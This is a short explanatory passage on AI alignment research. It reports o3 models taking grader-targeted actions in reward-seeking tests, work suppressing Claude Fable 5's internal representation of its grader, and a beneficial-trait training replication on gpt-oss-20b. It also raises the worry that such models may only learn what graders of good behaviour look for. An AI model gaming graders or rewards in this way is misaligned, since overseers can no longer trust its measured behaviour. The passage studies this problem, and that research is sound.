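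Many language models write out their reasoning, which provides a kind of evidence that image classifiers lack. This evidence is informative but incomplete. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

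Agents often learn what their designers intended. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins corrected most of the problem. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. After 100 training steps, gpt-oss-20b showed more of these traits in subjects it had not trained on, did better on separate tests of alignment, and was harder to push into bad behaviour with a hostile persona. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because the training examples were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

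Those results are what designers would hope to see, but a model could also produce them by learning to recognise what graders of good behaviour look for. To check for this, researchers would need to run a contrastive test, like the one on o3, on the model trained in beneficial traits.
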